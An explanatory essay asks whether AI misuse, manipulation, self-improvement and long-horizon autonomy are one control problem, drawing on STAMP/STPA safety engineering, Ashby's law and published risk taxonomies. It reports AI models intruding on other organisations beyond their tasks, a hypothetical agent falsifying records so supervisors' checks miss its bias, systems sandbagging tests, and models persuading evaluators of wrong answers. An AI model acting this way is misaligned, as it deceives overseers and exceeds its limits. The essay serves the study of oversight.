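# Whether misuse, manipulation, self-improvement and long-horizon autonomy in AI are one control problem or several

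## The question and the terms it uses

Misuse, manipulation, self-improvement and long-horizon autonomy are four dangers that researchers associate with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The systems involved are mostly general-purpose ones that can write text, produce computer code and do many other tasks. Some are agents, which use tools and act on the web or on other computers with little human oversight. Some people who work on AI risk regard the four dangers as forms of a single failure, in which people have too little control over the systems they build and use. Others see separate failures with separate causes, which happen to involve the same technology. The disagreement matters because a government or company with limited money and staff has to decide whether it needs one kind of safeguard or several.

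### Four labels of different kinds

Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system with the intent to cause harm. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that hackers had used its AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic said the hackers very likely came from a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to *AI industry debate*, a September 2026 news explainer in The Korea Times.

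Manipulation is influence on people's beliefs or choices that works by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment on which more than 100 experts advised, describes an experiment in which AI systems received feedback on their answers. The feedback made the systems better at convincing human evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

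Self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, with people doing a shrinking share of the work. For example, a developer's current model writes the training code for the next one, runs the experiments and chooses among the results, while the staff who used to do this work check less and less of it.

Long-horizon autonomy is an AI system's ability to pursue a task over many steps without human direction in between. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its own system had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. In both cases the models went beyond the task people had set them, though The Korea Times reports that people had disabled some of the guardrails.

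The four labels describe different aspects of a case, so one AI incident can carry all of them. Misuse refers to who intends the harm, manipulation to a means of causing it, self-improvement to a process of change, and long-horizon autonomy to a condition under which a system operates. Suppose that a criminal group sets an agent to defraud pensioners. The agent works through a list of names for three weeks without further instruction and wins each victim's trust under an invented identity. Every weekend it retrains a copy of its own model on the conversations that brought in money, and the better copy takes over on Monday. This fraud falls under all four labels, so adding up the cases under each would count it four times.

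The difference in kind also shows in regulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool that developers can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter lists risks separately from their possible sources. Autonomous operation, long-horizon planning and self-improvement are listed as sources. Manipulation is in both lists, as something a model can do and as a harm to society. Misuse is not one of the listed risks, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. However, the weapons and cyber entries mention malicious actors, and the list of sources includes the number and motivation of people who might misuse a model. One can therefore ask whether the harms under each label arise in the same way and can be controlled by the same measures,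 but it makes little sense to ask whether the four are "the same thing".

### Control, misalignment and loss of control

Control is the ability of an identified person or body to keep a system within set limits, correct it and stop it. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues similarly defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. The person or body must be identified because one party can have control while another lacks it, so anyone who claims that control failed has to say whose control. In the cyberattack of 2025, the hackers had control of the system because they directed it and got useful work out of it. Anthropic, whose rules the attack broke, did not have control of that use while it went on.

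Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) build this relativity into their theory in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They hold that control always belongs to somebody at some level, and that one can lose it at a low level while keeping it at a higher one. They also define control without reference to machines, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook lacks control if what he cares about is his dinner. This wide definition includes losses that involve no runaway machine. For example, when fake evidence made with AI overwhelms a court, the judges lose control of their own work although no AI system has gained any.

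If control means getting what one set out to get, as it does in the broader sense, then almost every harm is a loss of control for somebody. A defrauded pensioner has lost control of her savings, as had the victims of forged cheques long before computers. All four AI risks therefore count as control problems before anyone has looked at any cases. Chin and colleagues openly accept this consequence and hold that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. But the narrower sense is better for deciding whether the four risks are one problem, because it leaves the answer open.

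Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its designers or users intend. For example, in an experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place, because it had learned to go to a location rather than to collect the coin. The agent was misaligned, but the researchers still had control of it, since they could end the game at any time.

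People can also lose control without misalignment. Chin and colleagues describe four routes to losing control, and goal misalignment is only one of them. In the other three, people become unable to set or revise their goals, the feedback they steer by breaks down, or more disturbances arrive than they can handle. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, likewise treat malfunctions other than misalignment as a separate trigger that might remain even if somebody solved the alignment problem. Alignment is also relative to a target, the person or group that the agent is aligned with; for example, an agent that faithfully serves a fraudster is aligned with him but badly misaligned with everybody else.

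Two prominent definitions of loss of control differ on whether control must be hard to regain. The European Commission's Code refers to risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not they can recover it. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". Stix and colleagues noted this difference when comparing the Code with the 2025 edition of the safety report, which required that there be no clear path back to control. The 2026 wording also covers cases where recovery is possible but "extremely costly". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording because it limits the term to scenarios that pose catastrophic or existential risk.

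Depending on the definition used, analysts could count several losses of control among the July intrusions or none. The intrusions are at least candidates under the Code, since the developers had failed to direct their models reliably. They qualify under the 2026 safety report only if regaining control was extremely costly.

The two texts also treat causes differently. The Code's definition of loss of control lists possible sources, including misalignment, self-improvement and deception. Bengio and colleagues define the outcome separately from its three conditions: a system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. All four risks can contribute to these conditions. The capabilities include persuasion and autonomous planning. The propensity may come from a person who instructs the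 system to undermine control, and companies may deploy the system in sensitive settings such as AI research.

A workable definition of loss of control is a state, of any duration, in which nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. The three abilities come from the Code, and "nobody" is based on the word "anyone" in the safety report. Ordinary misuse falls outside this definition because the misuser controls the system. Misuse, manipulation, self-improvement and long unsupervised work may all lead to loss of control, but that is weak evidence that they have a common cause.

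### Four claims behind one phrase

Someone who calls the four risks "one control problem" may be making any of these claims:

1. One description fits all the risks.
2. The risks have a common cause, that is, one factor whose removal would lower several of them at once.
3. One remedy lowers them all.
4. One measurement warns of them all.

Problems that fit one description may not have a common cause or a common remedy, so one of these claims should not be inferred from another. For example, a hotel might have four fires in ten years. A guest starts one on purpose, a frayed cable starts another, a cook forgets a pan of hot oil, and lightning strikes the roof. One description fits all four, since each fire needs heat, fuel and oxygen. They have no common cause of any practical interest, because locking up the guest does nothing about the cable. Sprinklers are close to a common remedy, since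 water cools a burning curtain however the fire started, but water spreads burning oil. Smoke detectors warn of most fires, but not of one set by someone who has first removed the batteries.

So a common remedy does not prove a common cause. Inferring a common remedy from a common cause is more reliable, but it assumes that somebody can remove the cause. A dry summer makes every forest fire more likely, but no fire brigade can change the weather. And a common cause provides a warning only if people can observe it in time.

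The first claim is the easiest to establish for AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) trace how control over an AI system can fail, using a method from safety engineering that treats every safety problem as a loss of control over some process. They note that their framework does not attempt to address alignment and does not yet fully cover systems that improve themselves or settings with several AI agents. One vocabulary may well describe all four risks, but whether the same fix works for each has to be settled case by case.

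The second claim can be trivially true. Removing capable AI systems would lower all four risks, just as removing the oxygen would have prevented all four hotel fires. This may be an argument for slowing development, which some researchers have called for, but the existence of capable AI explains very little about why one system deceives its evaluators and another helps a burglar. A common cause is informative when it is narrower than the technology as a whole and accounts for a large part of each risk.

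In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe several possible common causes, which they call risk amplifiers. One is competition between developers, which creates pressure to release systems before adequate testing and, in their view, makes every category of risk more likely and more severe. If they are right, competition is a common cause in the sense defined here. How much risk would remain without competition is a separate question. Hackers, for example, would still want to break into government agencies even if only one company in the world made AI models.

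### What makes a grouping useful

A grouping is useful when it predicts which intervention will work, and the same cases may need different groupings for different interventions. For example, the letters on fire extinguishers group fires by fuel, because the fuel determines whether water will help or do harm. The police group fires by culprit, because an arrest prevents only the fires that person would have lit.

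Grey and Segerie categorize harms by who or what bears primary responsibility (a person, an AI system, or the interaction of many actors) in order to find where somebody could intervene. In a case of misuse, the system may work exactly as its designers planned, so correcting its goals would not fix the problem. They concede that their categories overlap and that most real cases will combine several causes. The categories are still useful if they direct people to the right fix more often than a single category would.

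Stix and colleagues recommend that an AI system receive only the permissions it needs for its task. For example, an agent that handles a firm's correspondence might have no permission to make payments. If that restriction holds, the agent cannot empty the firm's account, whether it has acquired a strange goal or merely misread an invoice. The firm does not need to find out which happened, so for this safeguard, misaligned and malfunctioning agents belong in one group even though the causes of their behavior differ.

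In a third case, a thief has copied the model and runs it on his own computers, where he sets the permissions, so the firm's restriction has no effect on him. Anyone who had grouped all three cases as "insufficient control" and expected one safeguard to cover them would have been wrong. One can keep the grouping by counting protection against theft as a form of control too, but the firm then has two safeguards to build and pay for, which it could not have learned from the word "control" alone.

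## Safety as a control loop, and the case for one problem

The best-developed theory behind the one-problem view comes from safety engineering. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A safe system stays within its safety constraints, the limits it must respect to avoid harming people. An accident happens when machines, people and organisations interact in a way that breaks one of these limits. For example, the pressure in a chemical reactor must stay below a certain value, and the reactor can explode if neither its operators nor its equipment keep it there.

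With the control-loop model, we can ask the same two questions about misuse, manipulation, self-improvement and long-horizon autonomy in AI: who should have enforced the limit, and why did they fail?

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older methods of safety analysis explain an accident as a chain of failures. For example, a car's brakes fail, so it does not stop in time and hits the car in front. On this view, engineers prevent accidents by making parts more reliable or by putting barriers between one event and the next. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, accepts that parts still fail but argues that many modern accidents happen while every part works as intended.

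Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, where every safety device worked as designed until the reactor burst. Workers had replaced the catalyst pellets in the reactor and were restarting it. The procedure was to warm the reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid hydrocarbon. The ethylbenzene reacted with the pellets and gave off gas, which raised the pressure. A protection system then closed the outlet to the flare, which burns off waste gas, because liquid must not get into it. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief valves. The reactor exploded, throwing burning pellets at two people working nearby.

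Software makes such accidents more likely. Leveson's *An STPA Primer* (2013) points out that a program can be perfectly reliable, always doing the same thing and meeting its specification, and still be unsafe because the specification is wrong, so making it more reliable would not make it safer.

### Round the loop

STAMP represents the enforcement of safety constraints as a control loop. A controller (a person, an organisation or a program) issues a command, and an actuator, such as a valve, carries it out, changing the process under control. A sensor reports on the process, and the controller uses the report to update its process model, its picture of what the process is doing and how it will respond. The controller bases its next command on this model, so even a competent and well-meaning controller can give a disastrous command if the model is wrong.

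At Moerdijk the operators were the controllers and the reactor was the process. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots that formed, and the operators had no figure for how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the alarms and pressure swings were normal for a start-up. Like the plant's designers, they believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The operators thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, so they added heat.

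In practice, control loops are layered, with managers controlling the operators and regulators controlling the company. At Moerdijk, the operators had written their own start-up instructions without the necessary experience, and no safety expert had reviewed them. The government inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right documents. Leveson also counts these failures as causes of the explosion, because a manager or inspector with better information could have corrected the mistake before anyone switched on the heat.

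### Four kinds of unsafe command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns the model into a procedure that engineers can apply before an accident. They name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad circumstances. They draw the control loops and list the commands that would be unsafe. Then, for each of these commands, they work out scenarios in which a controller might give it.

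A command can be unsafe because it is missing, unneeded, mistimed or of the wrong duration. Barrett and colleagues, who adapted the method to AI in December 2025, illustrate these four cases with an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags any in which someone is planning a bombing. Human supervisors check samples of its work and can adjust the agent or take it out of service. A command is missing if they leave an inadequate agent in service, and unneeded if they update an agent that was working well and so introduce new errors. It is mistimed if they withdraw a bad agent too late. The duration is wrong if they withdraw a bad agent but put it back to work because they wrongly believe it is safe.

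More control does not always mean less harm, because supervisors can give unneeded commands. In one scenario, the agent learns to recognise bomb plots by patterns that are more reliable than the supervisors' keywords. The supervisors notice that it has stopped flagging some chats that contain the keywords, and they order it to return to the old method. It obeys, which makes the agency more likely to miss a bomb.

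STPA also covers commands that are correct but have no effect. At Moerdijk, workers could not operate three containment valves remotely, and the fire at first kept them from operating the valves by hand.

Barrett and colleagues' general framework includes a table that traces effects back to causes. One row covers the kill switch, a command that shuts the AI system down. The hazard is that the system breaks some safety constraint, X. The unsafe command is either missing, because the controller does not press the switch, or of the wrong duration, because the controller lets the system run for too long. The cause is the controller's process model, which assumes that the system has the goals its designers intended. The system actually has different goals, and obeys commands only when they do not interfere with those goals. The last column lists the features of AI behind this scenario: misalignment,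 agency (the capacity to act on goals of its own) and situational awareness (the ability to recognise its own circumstances, including how people oversee it).

Suppose that constraint X requires the intelligence agency's agent to flag every bomb plot it detects. In another of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, the agent picks up misinformation on the internet and comes to treat one group as harmless whatever its members write. It also manipulates the records so that the samples its supervisors check do not reveal this. The kill switch works throughout, but the samples look good, so the supervisors leave the agent running until it misses a plot by that group.

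Barrett and colleagues also read the row from cause to effect to find places to intervene. In the example, the developer could try to prevent the misalignment, or the supervisors could compare the agent's flags with threats they learn about from other sources. The table helps more with the second remedy, because it identifies misalignment as a cause but doesn't show the developer how to train a better agent.

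### Why a controller needs many responses

A result from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, limits what any controller can do. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called it the law of requisite variety and summed it up in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as "only variety can destroy variety". A controller that faces many different disturbances needs many different responses to hold the outcome steady.

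Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as an inequality:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses, and V(E) is the variety of the outcomes that remain. K stands for buffering, which absorbs some disturbances without any response, as the thick walls of a house even out the temperature. One can measure variety in bits, with two possibilities making one bit, four making two and eight making three.

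Suppose a controller has two possible responses to eight kinds of disturbance, and no buffer. Then V(D) is 3 bits, V(R) is 1 and K is 0, so V(E) is at least 3 − 1 − 0 = 2 bits, which means at least four different outcomes. Counting gives the same result, because the controller must use one of its responses for at least four disturbances, and the law assumes that different disturbances met with the same response lead to different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the controller needs eight responses, or a buffer that removes the remaining two bits.

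An off switch can be an exception to the law because it breaks the law's assumption. Whatever an agent was doing, it ends up off, so eight disturbances lead to the same state. This is why shutdown is so attractive as a common remedy for different AI risks. But it works only on harm that has not happened yet. If one agent has already published private files and another has deleted a customer's records, switching both off repairs neither kind of damage, and each needs a different response.

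Some advocates of STAMP apply the same idea to government. *The role of the STAMP model in the emergence of AI perils* (Chatzimichailidou, Dokas and Guo, 2024) argues that a regulator needs a "requisite variety" of knowledge and expertise to write effective rules for AI. The analogy is reasonable, although nobody has counted the disturbances a regulator faces or the responses it can make.

Ashby's law supports only part of the one-problem view. It gives a general reason why overseers fail: they have too few distinct responses for the problems they face. But it also implies that a single safeguard is unlikely to work for all four risks. An overseer with only one response will mishandle at least one of a fraudster, a deceptive model and an agent that has worked alone for a week, unless all three happen to need the same response.

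### A coding agent inside a laboratory

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes work applying methods of this kind to the most advanced AI systems as comparatively limited. One of the more detailed attempts is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. It studies an AI agent that writes code inside the company that develops it. The company is a generic one, reconstructed from existing laws and the public documents of developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

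Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as the point when staff can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They assumed that the company already monitors its agents, reviews their code and limits their permissions, and then used three methods to look for the remaining risks.

Carlucci and colleagues used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which examines a system's plans for gaps, and found four important tasks that the public documents assign to nobody. These include pausing or restricting a model in which the company has lost confidence and reporting safety incidents to the regulator. The documents name an officer who may deploy a model inside the company before a full audit is complete, but nobody who may cut back a model's use. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned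 these tasks without saying so, but outsiders cannot check.

With STPA, they modelled a safety team, a software engineer and the agent as three controllers that act, directly or indirectly, on the company's code. They listed eight hazards. Their example of an unsafe command is a shutdown that the safety team orders after the agent has already produced something harmful. This can happen because the company's decision procedure takes too long or a warning is waiting in a queue. In public descriptions of monitoring, a person looks at a flagged case about half an hour after the agent has finished. The shutdown can come too late even when the monitor, the safety team and the off switch are all working normally.

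The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) asks whether small, normal variations in people's work can add up to an accident. Carlucci and colleagues identified four ways in which this could happen:

- The safeguards loosen together. Staff grant more exceptions to the rules, remove alarms that have never caught anything and review more code in the same number of hours.
- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitoring is still adjusted to the old one.
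- The agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard by which reviewers judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation together with its code, so they tend to confirm what it claims to have done.

None of this shows that any real company has such problems. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, did not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity, and regard their results as candidates for developers to check. They also used a language model to help generate scenarios, which may have affected what they found. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to evade the safeguards, which would be false for an AI agent that adapts its behaviour to avoid detection.

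### The four risks in one loop

The control loop has a place for each of the four risks, as the following table shows.

| Risk | Part of the loop | What goes wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Controller | A person who intends harm gives the commands, and the system may carry them out perfectly. |
| Manipulation | Sensor and process model | Misleading reports give the controller a false picture. |
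| Self-improvement | Process | The system changes, so the controller's picture and safeguards no longer fit it. |
| Long-horizon autonomy | Timing of reports and commands | The system does a lot between two checks, and a correction arrives too late. |

The table supports the claim that one description fits all four risks, but it gives no reason to expect one remedy, because the risks affect different parts of the loop. For example, a faster sensor does not help when the person in charge intends to misuse the system.

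A stronger version of the one-problem view starts from the controller's process model, meaning its understanding of the system, which can be wrong in all four risks. A manipulative system gives its overseers false information. Self-improvement makes their understanding out of date, and an agent that works unsupervised for days can change things faster than they learn about them. In misuse, the developer may see every request without knowing the user's purpose. One possible common cause, then, is that overseers do not know what a system is doing and for whom. This cause is much more specific than the existence of capable AI, and better monitoring should reduce it.

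However, some of the risk would remain even if overseers knew everything. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who realise they should take a system offline but are unwilling to, because their organisation earns money from it or essential services now depend on it. A developer also could not switch off a stolen copy of its model just by knowing about it.

Management is another candidate. In Leveson's account, the events that directly produce an accident are usually unique to it, while the reasons nobody prevented them, such as complacency, production pressure and poor reporting, recur throughout an industry. She therefore expects changes in management to bring the broadest improvement. She also objects to the popular Swiss cheese model, in which safeguards are slices of cheese and an accident happens only when the holes line up by chance. The model assumes that the slices are independent,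 but one bad management decision can make holes in several of them. The pesticide plant at Bhopal, in India, had many protective measures before the gas disaster of 1984, but poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure had undermined them, and the company had turned some off.

The loosening of safeguards that Carlucci and colleagues describe would work the same way. In their model, one set of policies governs the developers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring, so a drift in those policies weakens all four at once. Competition, one of Grey and Segerie's risk amplifiers, might likewise lead a company to spend less on vetting customers, independent tests and supervising its agents. If that happens often, management pressure is a real common cause. The evidence from chemical plants is good, but the claim about AI companies is still an inference from published documents.

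### Whether the view is empty

Like the broad definition of control, STAMP is open to the objection that almost every harm fits it. Leveson herself holds that it can be used to analyse nearly any type of loss, including pollution and damage to a company's reputation. If it fits losses that varied, the fact that it also fits four AI risks is no evidence that those risks have anything special in common.

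The word "control" can also make STAMP seem to fit AI more closely than it does. Chatzimichailidou and colleagues recommend STAMP for AI partly because it agrees with the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which listed "loss of control" among the most extreme risks. But in STAMP, a valve that closes at the wrong moment counts as a loss of control, even if someone can still stop the system.

Defenders of the method can reply that it does more than redescribe accidents, because it produces specific constraints that engineers can build into a system and test. For each of their eight hazards, Carlucci and colleagues wrote three constraints, one to prevent the hazard, one to detect and correct it, and one to recover from any losses. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) argues that scenarios from STPA could give developers a more accurate view of a risk than unstructured analysis,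 even when they deploy a model without strong proof that it is safe.

Some evidence from other industries suggests that a thorough conventional analysis can miss things. Leveson describes a study in which separate expert teams analysed the same part of a fertiliser plant, one with STPA and the other with HAZOP, a standard method that looks for deviations from normal operation. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. This is a single case reported by Leveson, who invented STPA, and she says that there have been very few scientific comparisons.

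The reply is strongest for long-horizon autonomy. One of Carlucci and colleagues' constraints requires overseers to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the agent can carry it out. If they cannot, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output until they catch up. For example, if a review takes 30 minutes and the agent can put a change into use in two, the company must delay each change by at least 28 minutes. Anyone who can time the changes can check whether it does.

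For manipulation, the reply works when the targets are the system's own overseers. Carlucci and colleagues require independent verification of the agent's output before it enters the company's code, and they want people to have access to monitoring data that no automated component has filtered. A company could also ask reviewers to read the code before the agent's explanation of it. These measures are specific, but the constraint requires "effective" verification, and engineers would still have to find out whether reviewers can spot a persuasive mistake. When the targets are the public, any constraint is hard to write because no single controller is responsible for what citizens believe. Barrett and colleagues have not yet fully addressed systems without a single controller.

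The constraints for self-improvement are less complete. Carlucci and colleagues demand that a system's tests and monitoring tools be independent of that system. This rule is clear enough to enforce, and it means a company should not let a model write the safety tests that it or its successor has to pass. They also demand that safeguards match the model's actual capabilities at all times, which is possible only if somebody knows those capabilities. Barrett and colleagues include both overestimates and underestimates of capability among the causes of lost control, and they mention that a model might deliberately perform badly in tests. An analyst would also have to redraw the loop whenever a new model changes how the company trains or supervises the next one. Barrett and colleagues have not yet worked out this case, and they concede that some very advanced systems may have no effective control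 structure. The analysis could then still show designers that they should not build them.

The reply is weakest for misuse. In principle STPA covers deliberate harm, since Leveson says it makes no distinction between intentional and unintentional causes. But Barrett and colleagues left malevolent people out of their study, and the security measures that Carlucci and colleagues assume are not designed to stop hostile states or sophisticated insiders. One could add a constraint that a developer must block any account that uses its model to break into computers before the break-in succeeds. But a request to find weaknesses in a server may come from a criminal or from the firm that owns the server. To tell them apart, the developer needs to know who the user is and whether they have permission to test that server, which better supervision of the model will not reveal. The measures for the other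 three risks, such as a delay before new code goes into use, a second reviewer and an independent safety test, don't help much either, because they don't stop a criminal who needs one answer and gets it in seconds.

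## Dividing the risks by cause, and the case for separate problems

People who see several control problems rather than one usually start by distinguishing harmful users from faulty systems. If a chatbot correctly tells a burglar how to open a locked window, the chatbot has worked and the burglar is to blame. Writers on AI risk call this misuse. They call it an accident when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits a lamp post, because nobody wanted the crash and the machine is at fault. This split was already a prevailing approach when Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised it in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019).

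Misuse and accidents have different remedies. A government can reduce misuse by deterring malicious people or denying them access to the technology. Engineers can reduce accidents by building systems that cope with unfamiliar conditions and whose workings people can inspect. The simplest argument for treating the risks as separate problems is that neither set of remedies does much about the other risk.

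### Structure as a third kind of cause

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system misbehaves. They gave the example of the railways before the First World War, which nobody misused and which ran as their designers intended. On one prominent but disputed interpretation, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a very large war.

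They proposed a structural perspective, which focuses on the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. To apply it, one asks whether changing a single person's behavior would have greatly reduced the risk. Stopping one skier on a steep, snowy slope may not prevent an avalanche, because the next skier can set it off. It may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep.

AI can change the structure of a situation. Suppose it helps one country find another's missile submarines. The second country can no longer count on being able to retaliate, so in a crisis it has a reason to strike early. AI would have made nuclear war more likely even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

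Structure can also change how people build AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to the self-driving unit.

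Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more and better engineers might have helped Uber, but they argue that somebody also had to change the pressures on its engineers. Regulators and courts can do this within a country by setting rules and liability for every company at once, but no authority can do the same between countries. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed.

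### Krueger's objection and the replies

The AI researcher David Krueger went further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He argued that the split misleads people about existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. In his view, developers know about the danger but do not take it seriously enough, so "accident" wrongly suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming. He also objected that "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants. He argued that most people are only somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit.

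Krueger expects AI to be deployed recklessly and negligently. He considers this the default for any technology that can do great harm to outsiders, unless regulation prevents it. He therefore thinks that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. This amounts to a rival view that the risks are one problem, whose common cause is a set of incentives, including competition, rather than a lack of control over machines.

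Some replies to his post discussed the word "accident". Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, pointed out that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it implies that no particular company is at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but still worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

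Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, asked how Krueger would distinguish two disasters in which an AI system kills everyone. In the first, the people who turned it on wanted that to happen, and in the second they did not. Byrnes needs words for the difference because he finds that newcomers tend to assume the first, even after he has repeatedly told them he means the second.

Rob Bensinger added the case of a would-be dictator who builds a powerful AI system but fails to make it obey him. Bensinger classified this as an accident, because the dictator's goals make no difference if he cannot get the system to pursue them.

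Given these replies, it is still useful to ask whether the people who started the system wanted the outcome, because the answer determines whether a more obedient system would have helped. If Bensinger's would-be dictator had made his system obey, he would have avoided the accident and taken power. Krueger's point about blame can also be right, since a company may be grossly negligent without wanting the disaster it causes.

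But the question does not settle every case. Byrnes himself described a war in which each side orders its AI system to win and the two systems together kill everyone. Neither side wanted that outcome, though both systems did what they were asked. He agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse do not cover all the ways AI could cause an existential disaster. Krueger clarified that he objects mainly to presenting the two as the only options.

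A finer scale of intent is available from law. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, lists five grades:

- Intent: the person wants the harm.
- Oblique intent: the person knows that the harm will follow as a side effect.
- Recklessness: the person knows that it might follow.
- Negligence: the person should have known that it might.
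- Accident: nobody could have expected the person to know.

The Uber engineers were probably reckless on this scale, since it is hard to switch off an emergency brake without realising that it might be needed. Much of what Krueger fears is also recklessness, which the split between accident and misuse leaves out.

The post itself casts doubt on Krueger's estimate that most of the risk is structural. It treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, not a category of risk, so accidents and misuse can have structural causes too. For example, researchers who want publications and prestige may release a model that other people then use to spread misinformation. If every risk has a structural side, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of risks are structural. One can still ask how much a given risk would fall if the incentives changed, which is the relevant question when looking for a common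 cause.

### What the published classifications divide by

Current classifications of AI risk do not all use the same criterion. Bengio and colleagues divide risks by how the harm arises, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and on human autonomy. They place influence and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. But they also describe an experiment in which AI systems learned to convince evaluators of wrong answers without any malicious user being involved. Manipulation therefore belongs in two of the groups, depending on who or what produces it. Neither self-improvement nor long-horizon autonomy has its own section.

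The EU Code of Practice divides its main risks by what could happen. An earlier scheme, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), gave competition its own category, the AI race, alongside malicious use, organisational failures and rogue AI.

Google DeepMind chose remedies as its basis. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, groups the routes to harm by whether similar measures would address them. It has four areas:

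- Misuse, for which the company tests whether a model has the capability to cause harm. If it does, the company protects the model against theft and restricts how people can use it.
- Misalignment, for which the plan begins with good oversight of the model.
- Mistakes, in which there is no adversary and ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can greatly reduce the risk.
- Structural risks, a much larger area in which each risk often needs its own approach.

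Of the classifications, DeepMind's gives the most direct support for separate problems, because DeepMind would organise different work for misuse and misalignment. It is still a plan and not a result, and DeepMind's use of different measures does not rule out a single measure that could reduce both risks.

The largest collection of AI risks is the AI Risk Repository, based at MIT, which takes its risks from existing classifications (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, *The AI Risk Repository*). The March 2026 edition contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. One scheme sorts them by kind of harm, into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and another sorts them by cause, which the team could do for 1,480 of them. The shares for each part of the cause are as follows.

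| Question | Shares of the risks |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm? | AI system 42%, people 38%, other or unclear 20% |
| Is it intentional? | Yes 35%, no 35%, other or unclear 30% |
| When does it arise? | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, both or unclear 25% |

Less than half of the risks in the repository clearly fit the old split, even though the figures for people and AI, and for intentional and unintentional harm, are almost equal. Its published shares add up to about 23% for harms that people cause intentionally and about 20% for harms that AI systems cause unintentionally. The rest fit neither category, although many of these are unclear. About 9% of all the risks are harms that people cause unintentionally, which is where one might expect to find harms caused by careless developers.

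The percentages measure what writers on AI discuss, not how often the risks occur. A widely discussed risk may appear in the database dozens of times under slightly different names. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks are. A single reviewer classified each risk, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would classify them the same way.

The Uber crash shows how much a risk's classification depends on the question used to divide the risks. Bengio and colleagues' report covers only general-purpose AI, but its method would class the crash as a malfunction, because the car failed to stop and nobody was using it maliciously.

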